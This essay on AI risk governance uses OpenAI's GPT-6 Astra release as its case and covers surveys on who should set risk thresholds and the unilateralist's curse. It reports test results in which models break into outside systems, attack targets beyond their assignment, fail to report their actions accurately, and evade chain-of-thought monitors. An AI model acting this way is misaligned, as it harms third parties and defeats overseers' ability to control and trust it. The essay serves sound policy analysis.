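On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It expanded its safety tests and stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused some training for two weeks after models under test broke into another company's systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

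On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, but that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to allow a release. The release began two days later with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, while the strongest cyber features stayed with a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google have restricted their strongest cyber tools in similar ways.

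| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Restricted release from 3 September 2026 | No release, announced on 28 September 2026 |
| Who decided, under OpenAI's published rules | The chief executive or someone he designates | The same |
| Internal tests | Better than its predecessor at refusing harmful requests, but harder to monitor | Not good enough at staying within its authority or reporting what it had done |
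| Outside evaluators | Outside testers attacked its safeguards, and a British government institute tested it before release | None reported |
| Public input | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI's posts about Astra use "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who made the decision or whether anyone in the company disagreed. OpenAI gives much more detail about the tests. It reports that when testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, somebody who tried five unrelated tricks would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵), but would then face separate filters and monitoring.

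Another test gave the models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. (OpenAI gave 48% for Sol in its launch announcement, perhaps from a different version of the test.)

The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result, according to The Next Web. It ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's test involved a different situation, so both results may be accurate, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would be too confident that Astra stays within its assignment. OpenAI may have known the institute's result before the release, but the public learned of it more than three weeks after the release.

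OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in ordinary tests.

The restricted release and the shelving of GPT-6.1 both look defensible based on what OpenAI has published. Shelving GPT-6.1 cost the company sales, which is some evidence that it resisted its commercial interests. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models, because it never said how often a model may exceed its authority.

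Members of the public could have said something useful about the restrictions, though they could not have improved the hacking tests. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. A hospital's security staff might want Astra's full abilities immediately, while its patients might prefer that fewer people have them.

### How companies set their risk tolerance

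A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies agreed that a range of trusted actors should contribute. It also recommends that many stakeholders deliberate over the thresholds.

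*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators where available, when it sets its risk tolerance.

| Company | Consults the public or regulators on risk tolerance | Describes its tolerance in words | Overall score |
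|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 75% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 50% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 25% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% | 8% |

Even Google DeepMind's 10% doesn't reflect public consultation. The company earned it by mentioning high-quality research and information shared through industry forums.

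These scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company could consult people without getting credit for it. The assessment is also out of date for Anthropic, which replaced its May 2025 policy in February 2026. Still, OpenAI and Meta have widely publicised their other consultations, so they would probably have mentioned one on risk tolerance. OpenAI has asked thousands of people about chatbots' manners and political opinions, but apparently has not asked the public what chance of disaster is acceptable.

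None of the 12 companies states its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The companies also don't set a measurable standard for their safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for tricks like those testers tried on Astra. Without one, a company can decide that a refusal rate of 91.5% is high enough after seeing the result.

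### What experts and Americans want

Experts don't think companies should set these limits alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part in September and October 2024.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
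| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set them | +1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should give input | +1.43 |
| Civil society organisations should give input | +1.28 |
| AI companies should give input | +1.12 |
| The people most affected should give input | +1.04 |
| The public should give input | +0.66 |

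The experts favoured public input, but less than input from any other group they rated, including the companies. Some worried that the public lacked the technical knowledge to contribute. That concern may be justified for measuring a model's abilities, but it is a weaker reason to discount people's views on how much harm is acceptable. The experts also gave their highest rating to input from research institutions, where many of them work.

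Survey respondents were more worried about companies' motives. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds scored +1.54, the second-highest rating in the survey. Respondents were evenly split (0.00) on a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

Schuett and colleagues also report on an open consultation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran from July to October 2024. Forty-five people took part, at least three of whom also took the expert survey. The OECD advertised the consultation on its AI policy website, by email and on LinkedIn, and most of its six questions assumed some knowledge of AI policy. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. The responses include useful arguments about technical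 measures, but they are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025 (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). Respondents rated how important it is to monitor and oversee the most capable AI on a ten-point scale; 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10.

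Americans agreed much less about who should be in charge. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, they chose "none of the above" more often than any other answer. Among those who named an option, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a public-private one. This is surprising because 72% had rated American leadership in AI as important (6 or higher).

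Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant it literally and distrusted everyone on the list. The list also included no independent regulator, court or citizens' panel, and operating an AI system is a different job from deciding whether a company may release it. The survey shows strong demand for oversight, but not who Americans think should set the acceptable level of risk.

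### Whose idea of catastrophe?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small group with unusual values should not define catastrophic risk for everyone. They criticise a school of thought that, on their account, combines faith in technology with the view that the huge number of people who might live in the distant future matter most. In this school, an "existential" catastrophe includes anything that permanently prevents humanity from reaching its potential, even if nobody dies.

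How people define catastrophe affects which decisions look reckless. Suppose a ban on advanced AI would leave humanity comfortable but confined to Earth forever. Someone who thinks we should settle the galaxy might call that a catastrophe and accept considerable risk to avoid it, while most people might call it a good outcome. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how humans could go extinct separately from the ethical question of what future to aim for, and to give a wider range of people a say in that question.

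Their argument is strongest on definitions and values. It also applies to the experts in the forecasting tournament, many of whom had ties to effective altruism. But a narrow group can still be right about a danger, and even broad input can neglect people who have no voice in it, such as those not yet born. Wider input would make it harder for one philosophy to determine the definition unnoticed, but it would not guarantee a better one.

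Johannes Himmelreich argues the opposite in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), objecting to calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He considers the case for such participation weak because many uses of AI don't exercise the kind of power that calls for a public vote, and societies already have democratic institutions for those that do. Participation also takes time and money, and people with plenty of both tend to dominate it, so it may reinforce the injustices it is supposed to fix. He would rather make the agencies and officials who govern AI more democratic.

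These are good objections to a public vote on every model. They apply less well to setting an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe could affect everyone and few existing institutions have set such a level. Where a legislature has made no rule, leaving the decision to existing institutions means leaving it to the company. Himmelreich's remedy is also compatible with public input, because an agency could consult a citizens' panel on a limit that officials then adopt and answer for.

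### Setting the limit before the model exists

The usual practical objections to public input are that release decisions are made too quickly, involve trade secrets and dangerous details, and require technical knowledge. These objections are convincing if the public has to judge a particular model. The Cambridge board took four months to study gene splicing, whereas OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to release in 27 days. A company also could not responsibly show a large panel how to break into a widely used browser.

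But the public could help set the limit on risk in advance, and experts could judge whether a system meets it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes a process that would suit this division of work. A company first decides how much the probability of a given harm may increase. It then uses that risk threshold to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and bases most of its decisions on tests of those capabilities. According to the paper, regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. A regulator could consult a mini-public before doing so.

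1. A representative panel spends several weekends on what harms matter, how they compare and what benefits would justify some risk.
2. A regulator turns the panel's conclusions into risk thresholds, and explains any departure from them.
3. Specialists translate each threshold into capabilities and safeguards that they can test.
4. Outside evaluators test each new model, and the company may release it only if it passes.

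This largely answers the objection about speed, because the slow part happens before there is a model to release. Secrets and dangerous details also matter less. The 471 South Korean participants could weigh a stable power supply against the risk of an accident without seeing reactor blueprints. Similarly, a panel can consider the consequences of a cyberattack without learning how to carry one out.

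The technical problem is harder to solve. The public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the question was worded, so panel members can't simply name an acceptable probability. Their answers about preferences would probably depend on the wording too. It would be safer to ask them to compare concrete cases, such as whether they would accept one extra fatal accident per decade to find a treatment five years sooner, and to check whether different wordings produce consistent answers.

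The translation in the third step also gives experts a lot of power. Suppose the regulator decides that no release may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills at least 50 people. One specialist might think a model that can find unknown security flaws exceeds this limit. Another might think it doesn't, because most attackers lack the other resources they would need, and neither could prove the other wrong. The regulator should therefore publish the reasoning and have outside specialists challenge it. Otherwise, the company's staff could interpret the panel's limit however they want.

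A limit on each release may also fail to limit the total risk. If companies released 20 such models in a year, each exactly at the limit, the combined chance would be about 1 in 500. People who accept the risk from each release might reject the combined risk, so the panel should consider both.

Finally, new models raise problems that nobody listed. For example, a panel that met in 2024 might have set no limit on how well a model may hide its reasoning. Until the panel meets again, a company could apply stricter rules, but it should not be able to loosen the panel's rules on its own. This arrangement would cover only foreseen risks, but it would still provide more public limits than the 12 companies' frameworks do.

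### The unilateralist's curse

A careful company can't prevent a harmful release if a competitor thinks the danger is smaller. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, it happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea. The person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, so harmful actions happen too often even if everyone means well.

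Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of harmful model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%.

Better advice to each developer reduces the risk that at least one will release the model by mistake, but does not eliminate it. If public consultation halved every developer's error rate to 5%, at least one would still release the model 23% of the time. Each would have to cut its error rate to about 2% to bring the combined risk down to 10%, the risk from a single developer without consultation.

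A shared rule could do much more. The table compares three rules and adds the case of a beneficial model that each developer wrongly judges harmful 30% of the time.

| Rule | Harmful model gets released | Beneficial model gets released |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 41% | 99.8% |
| Three of the five must judge it safe | 0.9% | 84% |
| All five must judge it safe | 0.001% | 17% |

In this example, a majority rule prevents nearly all the harmful releases but also blocks about a sixth of the beneficial ones. Unanimity is slightly safer but blocks most of the beneficial ones. How to balance these errors depends on how bad the harm is and how valuable the benefits are, and the public could help decide that.

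The example assumes the developers make mistakes independently. If all five trusted the same flawed test, they would all be wrong together, and the harmful model would be released 10% of the time under any of the three rules. The curse would be weaker, but a vote would no longer help. This is a good reason to have evaluators who design their own tests.

Competitors probably couldn't vote on each other's products without breaking competition law, so a regulator would have to apply a common standard. Developers now make these judgments separately and sometimes disagree. Axios reports that in August, OpenAI paused some work days after Anthropic said its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but a pause at one doesn't prevent a mistake at another.

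Some companies' rules could even spread one company's mistake to others. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. This may be true for each company, but if they all reason this way, one careless release can lower everyone's standards. A binding industry-wide limit would remove that justification, whether or not anyone had consulted the public about it.

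### Employees, evaluators and the White House accord

Companies can also hear from more of their own employees, who often know things that no outsider does. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Signing such a letter can damage a career, which makes the letter more credible than an anonymous comment.

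Employees have interests of their own. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within five days. No citizens' panel has had such a fast and complete response from an AI company. But many of the signatories owned a stake in OpenAI and expected to sell shares soon, so their near-unanimity is weak evidence of whether the board had judged well. Employee letters are most useful when they contain facts that others can check.

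Embedded evaluators can do some of that checking. The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 arrived too late to help with the decisions about GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 but could help with later ones. They have fewer reasons than staff to want a launch, and the British institute's result on Astra shows how differently a model can behave in somebody else's test. They should therefore improve accuracy and make self-serving conclusions harder to defend. They would also be well suited to judging whether a model meets limits set by others.

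On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and relies on companies to police themselves.

The accord could still help companies that lack such controls. Stelling and colleagues scored only OpenAI and Naver above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk. But companies normally choose the auditors and directors who scrutinize them, and the accord doesn't address the unilateralist's curse unless all the signatories apply the same limit. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI followed its own rules when it released Astra, but under those rules OpenAI would still decide how much risk to accept.
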